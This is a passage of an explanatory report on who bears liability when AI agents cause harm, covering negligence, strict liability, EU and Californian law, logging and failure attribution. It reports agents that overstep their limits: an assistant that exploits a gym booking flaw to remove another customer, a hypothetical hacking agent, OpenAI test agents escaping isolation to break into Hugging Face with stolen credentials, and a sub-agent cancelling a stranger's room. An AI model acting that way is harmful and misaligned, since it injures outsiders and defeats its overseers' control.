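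The group saw difficulties at almost every stage of a claim. If Y owed a duty to Z and Z's customers, it could in effect owe one to the whole world. But Y intends its product for wide use, and people expect software firms to fix security faults. Hacking is also arguably an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" from running daily errands, which would make the losses too remote. Some members replied that such behaviour is foreseeable, because everyone in the industry knows agents do unexpected things.

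IMDA's group accepted that the harm could have happened even if everyone in the chain took reasonable care. Under negligence law, Z and its customers would then bear their own losses. How often this happens depends on what counts as reasonable care. The group noted that an agent's freedom can be a design choice, such as giving it a browser it can control. If a court asks only whether Y tested the agent and warned users, it may well find that Y was careful. It may be harder for Y to show that it was reasonable to release an agent that could treat a user being asleep as a reason to act without permission.

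### A gym's waiting list in Australia

A similar case with much lower stakes happened in Australia in 2026. Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI assistant whether it could move him to the top. The assistant used OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, with Anthropic's Claude as its model. According to 紫牛新闻's *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (2026), a Chinese report based on ABC News in Australia, the assistant found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person at the top of the list, which removed them and moved Andrew up to third.

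Andrew told the agent to undo the removal, but it couldn't, because the system did check who was making a booking or joining a waiting list. Only the person who had been removed could rejoin, and only at the back. The agent had also found a way to book classes weeks earlier than the gym allowed. Andrew then had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

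Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way the user didn't intend. It advises individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks and approve their actions, and online services to scan their software for flaws and authenticate users properly. This advice covers precautions for both users and websites but doesn't settle who is liable. 紫牛新闻 reports that legal experts couldn't say whether Andrew, the AI developer or the software supplier would be liable.

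The supplier seems to have the weakest defence on breach, because its system ran the right check when someone made a booking but not when someone cancelled one. Andrew is in a worse position than Alice in one respect, because he asked to move ahead of other people while she asked for a place in a class. But a waiting list also moves when people drop out, and he never told the agent to remove anyone.

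Nobody is likely to sue over a place on a waiting list. Even €600 may be too little to justify a lawsuit that needs technical experts, so an outsider with a sound claim may give up. IMDA's group suggested simpler and faster ways for consumers to resolve AI disputes. For losses of this size, these may matter more than whether the law applies negligence or strict liability.

### The argument over strict liability

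Under strict liability, Z's customers wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Some of IMDA's members supported it because victims could get paid while the firms argued among themselves about fault. It would also give firms a reason to limit what their agents can do. Some members compared an agent's unexpected behaviour to the escape of a dangerous substance, for which a landowner can be strictly liable under the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*. Others were wary of treating AI agents as dangerous things.

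Opponents of strict liability worried that firms would stay out of the market if they had to accept open-ended losses. An agent's errors can spread more widely and less predictably than the effects of a faulty appliance. Opponents also argued that strict liability treats a firm that invested in testing the same as one that didn't, and that users protected from liability would take less care.

The argument about testing is weaker than it looks, because although both firms owe the same after the same accident, the firm that tested should have fewer accidents and so pay less overall. Strict liability also gives firms a reason to reduce the risks that remain after reasonable precautions. Under negligence, a firm that meets the required standard pays nothing for the remaining accidents, however many bookings its agents make. The worry about open-ended losses is more serious, particularly for small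 firms that can't get insurance.

The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, or capping the damages. It also considered keeping negligence but making defendants disprove fault. The law professor Ryan Calo said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely on their own to adopt strict liability for AI makers, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence liability can still push firms towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

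### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU imposes strict liability for defective products, and its new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The Directive covers products that firms put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so which directive applies to Northway's assistant depends on when Northway launched it. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

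A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after release and how connected products will foreseeably affect it. The second factor is relevant to an assistant that delegates work to sub-agents.

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which includes a firm that sells a product under its own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built in the component, or agreed to its connection, and the component made the whole product defective. Northway is the manufacturer of its assistant, Arden made the model inside it, and Sela is the manufacturer of its sub-agent. Sela's sub-agent might also count as a component of Northway's product, since Northway set up its assistant to connect to whatever the assistant found in the registry.

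If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor can be liable if the victim can't identify any of these firms and the distributor doesn't name one within a month. Under the Directive, Maya isn't liable, and neither is a company that only uses someone else's AI agent, unless it substantially modifies the product.

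As under the GDPR, the victim can claim the full amount from any liable firm. The Directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In technically complex cases, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the victim shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

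Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. So even strict liability depends partly on what people could have known. A firm would find it hard to use this defence for an agent's general tendency to take shortcuts, which is now well known, but might use it for a new kind of failure.

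The Directive's main weakness for the stranger is that it covers only certain losses: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. Its recitals exclude pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination unless they result from one of those harms. The €600 is therefore probably not covered. The stranger could argue that Sela's sub-agent destroyed data by destroying the booking record, but the hotel uses that record professionally.

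Companies can't claim under the Directive, so it would not have helped PocketOS when it lost its database, or Z in IMDA's case. The identity-theft victims would probably fail because their losses were financial. But if an agent deleted somebody's family photographs, the owner could claim even if no firm had been careless. Axios expects the Directive to make it easier to get compensation for defective AI software, and it should do so for injuries. Agents that book, buy and pay mostly cause financial losses, which national law will still have to cover.

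### Ruling out autonomy as a defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. In a California court, Sela couldn't defeat the stranger's claim by saying that its sub-agent had decided by itself to cancel the room.

The law doesn't settle who pays. The stranger would still have to prove duty, breach and causation, and each firm could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that another firm was at fault. Under AB 316, Company Y could still argue that hacking was too remote from booking a class. Sela could blame the developer of its model, and that developer could blame Sela's instructions. All of them might be partly right, and AB 316 has no rule for dividing the loss.

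Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar view of autonomy. At an event on 25 September 2026, he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson also criticised human-like language about AI agents as a way to shield companies from the results of their own choices. Ferguson thinks regulators should use existing consumer-protection law before asking for new powers.

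The comparison works well for a firm that tells its agent to deceive customers, but less well for Andrew's assistant, which did something he hadn't asked for. On Ferguson's view, the software still can't be blamed, but that leaves open whether the user, the developer or the gym's supplier is responsible. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The stranger couldn't rely on the same law, because only the FTC can enforce its ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

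### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

The largest case so far has an unusually short chain. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as summarised in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). Hugging Face said the agents had apparently been looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they accessed five customer datasets.

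OpenAI had trained the models, built the test and set the task, so there was no separate deployer or user to blame for the harm to Hugging Face, the outsider. Even here the law is uncertain. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to what autonomous agents do. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to intentional access, and the break-in could have happened without anyone at OpenAI intending it. The stranger would face the same difficulty if they accused Sela of deliberately interfering with their hotel contract.

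California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided this problem by suing under other laws. In the suit, filed on 16 November, he accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that the public shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but disclosed only 27. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

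The state is seeking restitution, the surrender of profits, court orders to change OpenAI's practices, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two would owe $400,000 together if it counted 80 incidents, but they could owe far more if it counted every misled customer.

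Little of this would compensate an outsider. Penalties go to public funds, and restitution returns money that a defendant took improperly. OpenAI never received the money Hugging Face spent repairing its systems, and Sela never received the stranger's €600, so restitution would cover neither loss. Outsiders would benefit mainly from a court order that prevented the next break-in.

The US administration also prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable under current law.

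Two proposals in Congress would reduce that gap. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they don't put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The other, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. In Stanciuc's account, both focus on developers. That suits the Hugging Face case, but in a longer chain it could leave out the firm that gave an agent too much access.

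### Four rules for dividing the €600

Under the most familiar economic rule for assigning liability, the "cheapest avoider" pays, meaning whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose one booking in 1,000 leads to a wrongful cancellation that costs a stranger €600, an average of 60 cents a booking. Sela could prevent this for 2 cents a booking by checking who owns a reservation. Northway could prevent it for 30 cents by vetting sub-agents, and the developer of Sela's model could do so for 50 cents through extra training. Sela should therefore pay under this rule. In the gym case, the company that sold the booking software would probably pay, rather than any AI firm. However, courts would need to compare costs that firms keep private.

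Another approach scales liability to autonomy. The more an agent does without approval, the less its user pays and the more the firms behind it pay. This protects Maya, who approved neither Sela nor the cancellation. It also fits the view of some IMDA members that firms accept the risk of unintended behaviour when they give agents more freedom. But it doesn't divide the loss among Northway, Sela and Arden. A firm could also reduce its share by adding approval requests that users click through without reading, because the agent would then look less autonomous.

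IMDA's group also considered making one firm pay first and then recover shares from the others. Lawmakers could choose that firm because it has money or because it is close to the harm. In Maya's chain, Sela is closest to the harm and Arden is probably richest, so the choice could depend on which criterion lawmakers use. Northway is a reasonable compromise because it chose to connect its assistant to the registry and can require insurance for sub-agents.

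The last rule limits liability to parties within a set distance, such as one or two "hops" along the chain. This makes costs more predictable for distant suppliers. But IMDA doesn't specify where to start counting, which can determine who is liable. A firm could also avoid liability by putting another company between itself and the sub-agent.

Suppose Sela's sub-agent also runs on Arden's model, and the stranger can't recover anything from the hotel. A court assigns 60% of the fault to Sela (€360), 30% to Northway (€180) and 10% to Arden (€60). These shares are invented. Sela is insolvent and pays nothing. The last column shows how much the stranger never recovers.

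| Rule | Northway's final cost | Arden's final cost | Stranger's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm owes only its own share | €180 | €60 | €360 |
| Northway pays first and bears Sela's missing share | €540 | €60 | €0 |
| Northway pays first, and the solvent firms split Sela's missing share according to fault | €450 | €150 | €0 |
| Only the cheapest avoider, Sela, pays | €0 | €0 | €600 |
| Only firms within one hop of the stranger pay, which means Sela | €0 | €0 | €600 |

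In the third row, Northway's fault is three times Arden's, so Northway pays €270 of Sela's €360 and Arden pays €90. Somebody has to bear the missing €360, and Northway had a chance to check whether Sela could pay, while the stranger had none. Northway can also check before its assistant next hires a sub-agent. These are reasons to charge Northway €450 in total, though it may object that its mistake was worth only €180. Arden has a better objection, because it may not know which firms its customers hire. That could justify capping Arden's share of the missing money at, say, €50, with Northway paying the rest.

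If only the firm that could have prevented the harm most cheaply is liable, the victim may go unpaid when that firm is insolvent. A cap on how far up the chain liability extends has the same weakness, and it protects the larger firms further up when the victim needs them to pay. Under the rule that one firm pays first, the final shares can still depend on the cost of prevention, so lawmakers can compensate victims and still encourage the right firm to take care.

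### What disclaimers and indemnities can shift

A disclaimer in Northway's terms can limit what Maya recovers, subject to consumer law. It doesn't normally bind the stranger, who never agreed to it. IMDA's group thought disclaimers might still affect whether a firm owed a duty. That makes sense for someone who read the warning and relied on the agent anyway, but a disclaimer is a weak reason to deny a claim by someone who didn't know the agent existed.

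Warnings to users can sometimes defeat an outsider's claim. In *Walters v OpenAI*, the false statement could hurt the radio host only if a reader believed it, and ChatGPT's warnings about errors made that less likely. Schneier notes, however, that the Munich court that ruled against Google rejected the argument that people know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The argument is even weaker for AI agents, because Maya didn't have to believe anything for the stranger's room to be cancelled.

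A warning can also show that a firm took care, if it lets the next firm prevent the harm. If Arden tells Sela that its model sometimes cancels other people's reservations, Sela can add a check. If Arden says only that agents may behave unexpectedly, Sela won't know what to check for. The group found it hard to say which specific risks a firm should disclose when its agent can do almost anything.

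An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. If Sela has promised to indemnify Northway, Northway can pay the stranger €600 and recover all of it from Sela, even if a court would have put part of the fault on Northway. The promise doesn't reduce the stranger's claim, and it is worth nothing if Sela is insolvent. Under the EU's Directive, a manufacturer likewise can't use a contract to exclude its liability to a victim, but it can agree not to seek recourse from a small company that supplied a software component.

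Indemnities can also move a loss onto a customer. Northway's terms might require Maya to cover any claim that results from her use of the assistant. The stranger would collect €600 from Northway, and Northway would then bill Maya for it, even though she hadn't requested the cancellation and couldn't have prevented it. IMDA cites Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act as one of the limits on disclaimers. The Act allows an indemnity like this against a consumer only if it is reasonable. A business customer that signs the same terms may have less protection, so it should check them before letting an AI agent make bookings in its name.

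## Can anyone prove which link in the chain failed?

A court can divide the stranger's €600 according to fault only if it knows what each firm's software did. Northway may say that its assistant passed on Maya's price limit while Sela says that no limit arrived, and neither Maya nor the stranger can look inside either system. Even if a log identifies the faulty AI agent, it may not show whom to sue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when an agent acts through an account shared by several people, nobody may be able to tell who authorised it.

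### What a usable record contains

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs of AI agents to test methods of diagnosing failures. For each step, they recorded everything the agent received, what it produced and its exchanges with tools. They also recorded the agents' standing instructions and the design of the whole system. In an IAPP article, Navaie recommends linking such records to the versions of the model and tools in use. When work passes between firms, the record also needs to show who delegated the work and what permission they gave.

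A record of Maya's booking might look like this.

| Entry | Sender and recipient | Instruction or action | Permission to spend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya to Northway's assistant | Book a hotel room | Up to €1,000 | Task accepted |
| 2 | Assistant to registry | Find a booking agent | None | Sela's sub-agent |
| 3 | Assistant to Sela's sub-agent | Book a room for Maya, passport scan attached | No limit stated | Task accepted |
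| 4 | Sela's sub-agent to hotel | Cancel another guest's booking | None | Room becomes free |
| 5 | Sela's sub-agent to hotel | Book the room, non-refundable | No limit stated | €2,400 paid |

Each entry would also give the time, the firm behind each agent and the version of its model.

Only a comparison of entries 1 and 3 shows that the price limit disappeared at the hand-over. If Northway kept only what its agents wrote, entry 1 would be missing, and entry 3 would look like a request from a customer with no price limit. If Sela's copy of entry 3 matches Northway's, the assistant left the limit out. If only Northway's copy contains a limit, the message changed on the way or someone edited a log afterwards.

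The record also helps Sela explain the overspending. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) treats a travel agent's attempt to exceed its budget as primarily a failure of the agent or its authority, provided the system represented the budget correctly. That condition wasn't met here because Sela's sub-agent had no budget. The missing budget doesn't excuse what the sub-agent did in entry 4.

Firms keep most logs for debugging, and Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, point out that these logs don't establish who wrote each entry, what order the entries were written in, or whether any are missing. They propose that every agent sign its messages and cite the earlier messages it acted on. A recorder would then store the messages in a log that nobody could rewrite unnoticed. If entry 3 carried Northway's signature and cited entry 1, Northway could hardly deny that its assistant had received the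 limit and left it out. However, *HANSARD* (2026) cautions that tamper-evident logging can't prove that a log is complete, even though it can prove that the entries are intact. The agents may also have communicated through a channel that nobody recorded.

### How well can software find the failing step?

A chain of AI agents can produce logs that are too long for a person to read quickly, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the failed link. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. For each run, three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Before they discussed their annotations, each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own.

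Language models read the logs in one of three ways: all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the step with the error.

Newer models are much better at finding the decisive step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models the complete log, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found that step in roughly half the runs.

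Other researchers have built methods that reconstruct how an error spreads. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then flags suspicious steps, traces their effects, and asks a model which correction would have saved the task. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress.

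| Result | Failed runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 126 from automatically generated systems | – | 45–50% |
| Liao and colleagues | 126 from automatically generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | 58 from a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Deng and colleagues | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
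| Deng and colleagues, on artificial errors | 300 (89 for the agent score) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The last row comes from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, so they knew which step was at fault. But the inserted text can be recognizable on its own. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation found the faulty step in 95–100% of runs from two of the agent systems. The scores of around 50% on natural failures are therefore a safer guide to what these methods could do with Maya's booking.

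Better records may help as much as better methods. When Chen and colleagues gave a model only the agents' outputs, it identified the right step in 17% of their failed runs and the right agent in 54%. When they added the inputs and system details, those figures rose to 30% and 66%. They also estimate that developers can't reliably diagnose at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone. Logs that record only outputs would omit inputs like entry 1 in Maya's record.

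### What could a court do with a 72% answer?

In many civil cases, the claimant has to show that their account is more likely than not to be true. A method that names the right agent 72.3% of the time doesn't establish that Northway's assistant probably failed Maya, because the figure is an average over research tasks. Even in disputes like those in the benchmark, courts that followed the method would blame the wrong agent in 277 of every 1,000 cases.

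US courts can consider a technical method's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, while *HANSARD* notes that the EU laws it examines leave admissibility to national procedure. For now, the software seems most useful for directing a human expert to entries worth checking. If it picks the wrong agent but the same firm runs both, it still identifies the right firm, so it could be more accurate at identifying firms than agents.

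A larger difficulty is that the decisive step may not be the one that creates legal liability. Northway's omission helped cause both Maya's loss and the stranger's, so the Who&When definition attributes both to Northway, although the stranger has a stronger negligence claim against Sela. Chen and colleagues instead attribute a failure to a later component if it was responsible for catching the mistake and didn't. Their rule could attribute both losses to Sela if its sub-agent was supposed to confirm a budget before every booking.

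Du and Chen's method can assign responsibility to more than one firm. Suppose Northway's assistant left out the limit, but Sela's sub-agent would have ignored any limit because of a fault. Correcting either mistake alone wouldn't have saved Maya's money. Du and Chen calculate a firm's degree of responsibility as one divided by the number of things that would have to change, so each firm gets one half. They also report separately whether a firm had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether it caused the outcome, and what the harm was. A court couldn't use the degrees directly to divide the €1,400, because they aren't shares and don't have to add up to one.

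Some failures have no decisive step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and recommends that organisations assign accountability to particular roles in advance. Better logging can't replace such a rule, because even a perfect record of these actions wouldn't show any one agent to be at fault.

### Signed permissions and purchase mandates

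Proof is easier if the task comes with its limit in a form that software can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked digital credentials. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the AI agent, and the third is a statement, signed by the user, of what the agent may do and until when. The third credential refers to the other two, and a website can check all three before it accepts an order.

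In their own example, a holiday booking, the user authorises the agent to buy from particular booking services, which store the card and enforce the limit, instead of giving the agent a card number and telling it to keep to a budget. A language model can translate a plain instruction into a machine-readable rule, which the user then reviews. Maya's "no more than €1,000" would become a number in a signed credential, which is harder to lose than a phrase in a message.

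The credential also has to remain valid after the hand-over to Sela. The proposal *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require every system to check the entire chain of delegation to make sure no hand-over widened the permission. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that the credential name both the user and the agent. If an agent logs in as Maya, the hotel's records make it look as if she booked the room herself.

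Payment protocols apply the same idea to purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed "mandates". A user can sign one to approve an exact purchase and total or, if they won't be present, to set conditions such as a maximum price. A signed mandate would let Maya prove that she had set a limit, and the hotel's copy would prove that the hotel had received it.

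The stranger needs the name of a company more than proof of Maya's budget. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes admitting an AI agent to a market only if its identifier is tied to its owner's verified legal identity, including when another agent created it. An identifier in the hotel's log would then lead the stranger to Sela.

### What the common protocols leave out

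Many agents already communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects them to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects them to one another. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found in *AI Identity* that neither provides the full record a dispute would require. MCP does not cover identity, although it supports a common method of authorising access. A2A supports signatures that help detect tampering, but leaves decisions about identity and permission to other systems. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind buttons that let one app read another's data, handles a single delegation well but not a chain of them.

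In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain with several hand-overs. They also cite figures showing that many firms haven't taken simpler steps: 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Srinivasan reports that agent identity and authentication are among the initiative's main research priorities, and that a NIST concept paper considers how to adapt existing identity standards. Otsuka and colleagues note that the concept paper names five areas of focus but gives no guidance on implementation. A finished standard could help a court decide whether Northway kept reasonable records, but the concept paper gives a court little to compare those records with.

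### Who has to keep the record?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The logging duty is among the high-risk rules that the Digital Omnibus postponed, although Du and Chen describe it as already in force. It won't cover hotel bookings, and the Act doesn't expressly require firms to log the instruction that one company's agent passes to another's.

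Data-protection law gives Maya another way to get evidence. Besides asking who received her passport scan, she can ask Northway for the personal data it holds about her, which should include her original request. Navaie argues that a good trace makes such requests much easier to answer. The stranger can make the same request to Sela, but only after learning that Sela was involved.

Srinivasan argues that this is too little for a chain that crosses several firms. Without a record of what passed between the agents, a claimant would struggle to show which one caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the loss. She notes that automated trading and networks of connected devices have had similar problems. Much of the technology for tracing agents already exists, so she thinks the main thing missing is a law that makes firms use it.

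She would require a log of every hand-over, recording which agent acted, its instructions, its output and who built it. Her proposed identity standard would make the builder's name verifiable. Legislators would also choose a rule for dividing liability, such as a presumption that the lead agent's builder is primarily responsible unless the builder proves otherwise.

The logging requirement suits Maya's case, because entries 1 and 3 would settle the argument about the limit. But Srinivasan's list should also include the firm that runs each agent. If Sela had bought its sub-agent from a software company, the stranger couldn't tell from the builder's name who was using it. A duty to log also needs a consequence for firms that lose their logs, because otherwise Northway might benefit from losing entry 3. That consequence could be a presumption like those that already ease proof in some product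 liability claims.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

A complete log could create a privacy risk. If every firm in the chain stored Maya's passport scan as evidence, the scan could leak from several more places. The GDPR also limits how long firms may keep personal data. Northway could instead record that it sent Sela a passport scan, and keep a digital fingerprint of the file in the log rather than the file itself. Maya's price limit would have to remain readable, but it is much less sensitive.

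Firms may also object that disclosing logs would reveal trade secrets, such as their standing instructions or how their agents choose suppliers. *HANSARD* notes the opposite problem, that defendants routinely can't inspect the proprietary systems that produce the evidence against them. The trade-secret objection is weakest for the hand-over message, because Northway has already sent it to Sela. It is stronger for the rest of Northway's system, but a judge could let an independent expert inspect the relevant entries in confidence.

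The computing time seems manageable. In *Auditable Agents* (2026), checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so 39 such checks in a row would take about a third of a second. Human analysis takes longer, and the three experts behind Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. That much expert time might be affordable in a dispute over €1,400, but an expert witness would also have to write a report and answer questions about it.

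A model's written reasoning is the least reliable part of the record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that it may not match the strategy the model follows, though it remains one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. If the assistant wrote that it had left out the limit to save time, a court shouldn't treat that as a confession. Maya's claim against Northway doesn't depend on the assistant's reasoning, only on what the assistant sent and whether Northway took reasonable care to check it.

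Why the limit disappeared matters more if Northway wants to blame Arden. Northway could rerun the hand-over 100 times with its instruction to favour partner hotels and 100 times without it. If the limit disappeared 30 times with the instruction and twice without, Northway's own instruction would be the likely cause. If it disappeared 30 times either way, the evidence would point towards Arden's model or another part of Northway's set-up. Du and Chen's method can offer only this kind of statistical evidence for a model that Arden hosts, because the model may respond differently each time. Northway would also need the same version of the model, which Arden may have withdrawn by the time the case reaches court.

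## Whose instructions do current models put first, and do they keep to that order?

If Northway's tests show that the assistant dropped Maya's limit because of Northway's own instruction, the assistant put a company's commercial preference ahead of a customer's budget. Whether that counts as a malfunction depends on how Arden trained the model to rank instructions. Arden is invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the order they want their models to follow, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude.

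### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026 and is the eighth version since May 2024 (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記*, 2026). OpenAI reorganized it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one and found the order of priority among instructions "fundamentally unchanged" (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

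Every rule in the Model Spec and every instruction the model receives has a level of authority. When two conflict, the one with the higher level prevails. The table follows the wording of the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) and shows where the instructions in Maya's booking would rank if Arden had adopted the same order.

| Level | Who gives the instruction | What prevails over it | Example |
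|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Model Spec | Nothing in a conversation | Never help to build weapons of mass destruction |
| System | OpenAI | Root | Stricter rules for younger users |
| Developer | The API customer | Root and system | Northway: favour partner hotels |
| User | The person using the product | Root, system and developer | Maya: spend no more than €1,000 |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | Any of the above, even by implication | Avoid swearing |
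| No authority | Tools, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | Everything | A message from Sela's sub-agent |

Root rules mostly forbid things, and if two of them conflict, the model should do nothing. OpenAI separated the root level from the system level in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). It tries to keep the fixed root rules few and puts as much as it can at the guideline level, where users can easily change it. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to make fun of them. That request should generally override the default rule against abuse, but no request should get a user help with making a bomb.

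"Developer" here means a customer of OpenAI's API, the service through which other firms build on its models. In Maya's case, Northway is the developer and Arden holds OpenAI's position at the top. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can fill both roles. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, API customers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

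OpenAI gives its API customers wide latitude because it expects those that restrict users too much to lose them to competitors. That is plausible when the restriction is obvious, since someone whose chatbot refuses half their questions can switch to another. But Maya can't see Northway's standing instructions and may never find out that the assistant prefers partner hotels. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that API customers and users may have different goals, and that users may not know about the customers' messages.

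### How a model should work out which instructions apply

A conversation can contain dozens of instructions, and most of them don't conflict. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI described how the model should sort them:

1. Collect every instruction that might be relevant, from the Model Spec and from the system, developer and user messages.
2. Give each one the level of the message or section it came from.
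3. Drop any that conflicts with the wording or the implied purpose of a higher-level instruction.
4. Drop any that a later message at the same level contradicts or makes irrelevant.
5. Set aside any that looks like a mistake, and ask before taking a costly step.
6. Follow the rest, and say so if one of them is impossible.

If Maya raises her limit to €1,200 halfway through the task, the fourth step removes the old limit. If Northway built the assistant only for hotels and she asks it to rent a car, the third step removes her request.

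The third step requires judgement because it covers an instruction's purpose as well as its wording. In one of OpenAI's examples, a recipe app's user asks for sports news. The model has no instruction to refuse such questions, but it should infer that they are outside the app's purpose. The same reasoning helps Maya. Northway asked the assistant to favour partner hotels without mentioning customers' budgets, but a travel company doesn't normally want bookings that its customers will dispute. So even if no partner hotel has a room for less than €1,000, the sensible reading is that Northway wanted the assistant to favour partners only among the rooms Maya can afford.

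OpenAI's October 2026 revision adds a rule that preferences the model has only inferred may never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Suppose Maya's past trips suggest that she likes expensive hotels. The assistant could use that to choose between two rooms within her budget, but not to exceed the budget. The model must also distinguish what a user said from what it concluded. When the stakes are high, it should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that automatically pays bills stops to check when the payee's bank details have changed.

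### Messages from tools and sub-agents

Under the October 2025 version, the model should treat whatever a tool returns as information to use in the task. It shouldn't follow instructions in that information unless someone with authority has delegated that authority. A user might do this by asking the model to follow the steps on a company's internal web page. Even then, OpenAI wants the model to stop if a step looks suspicious, such as switching off a security setting.

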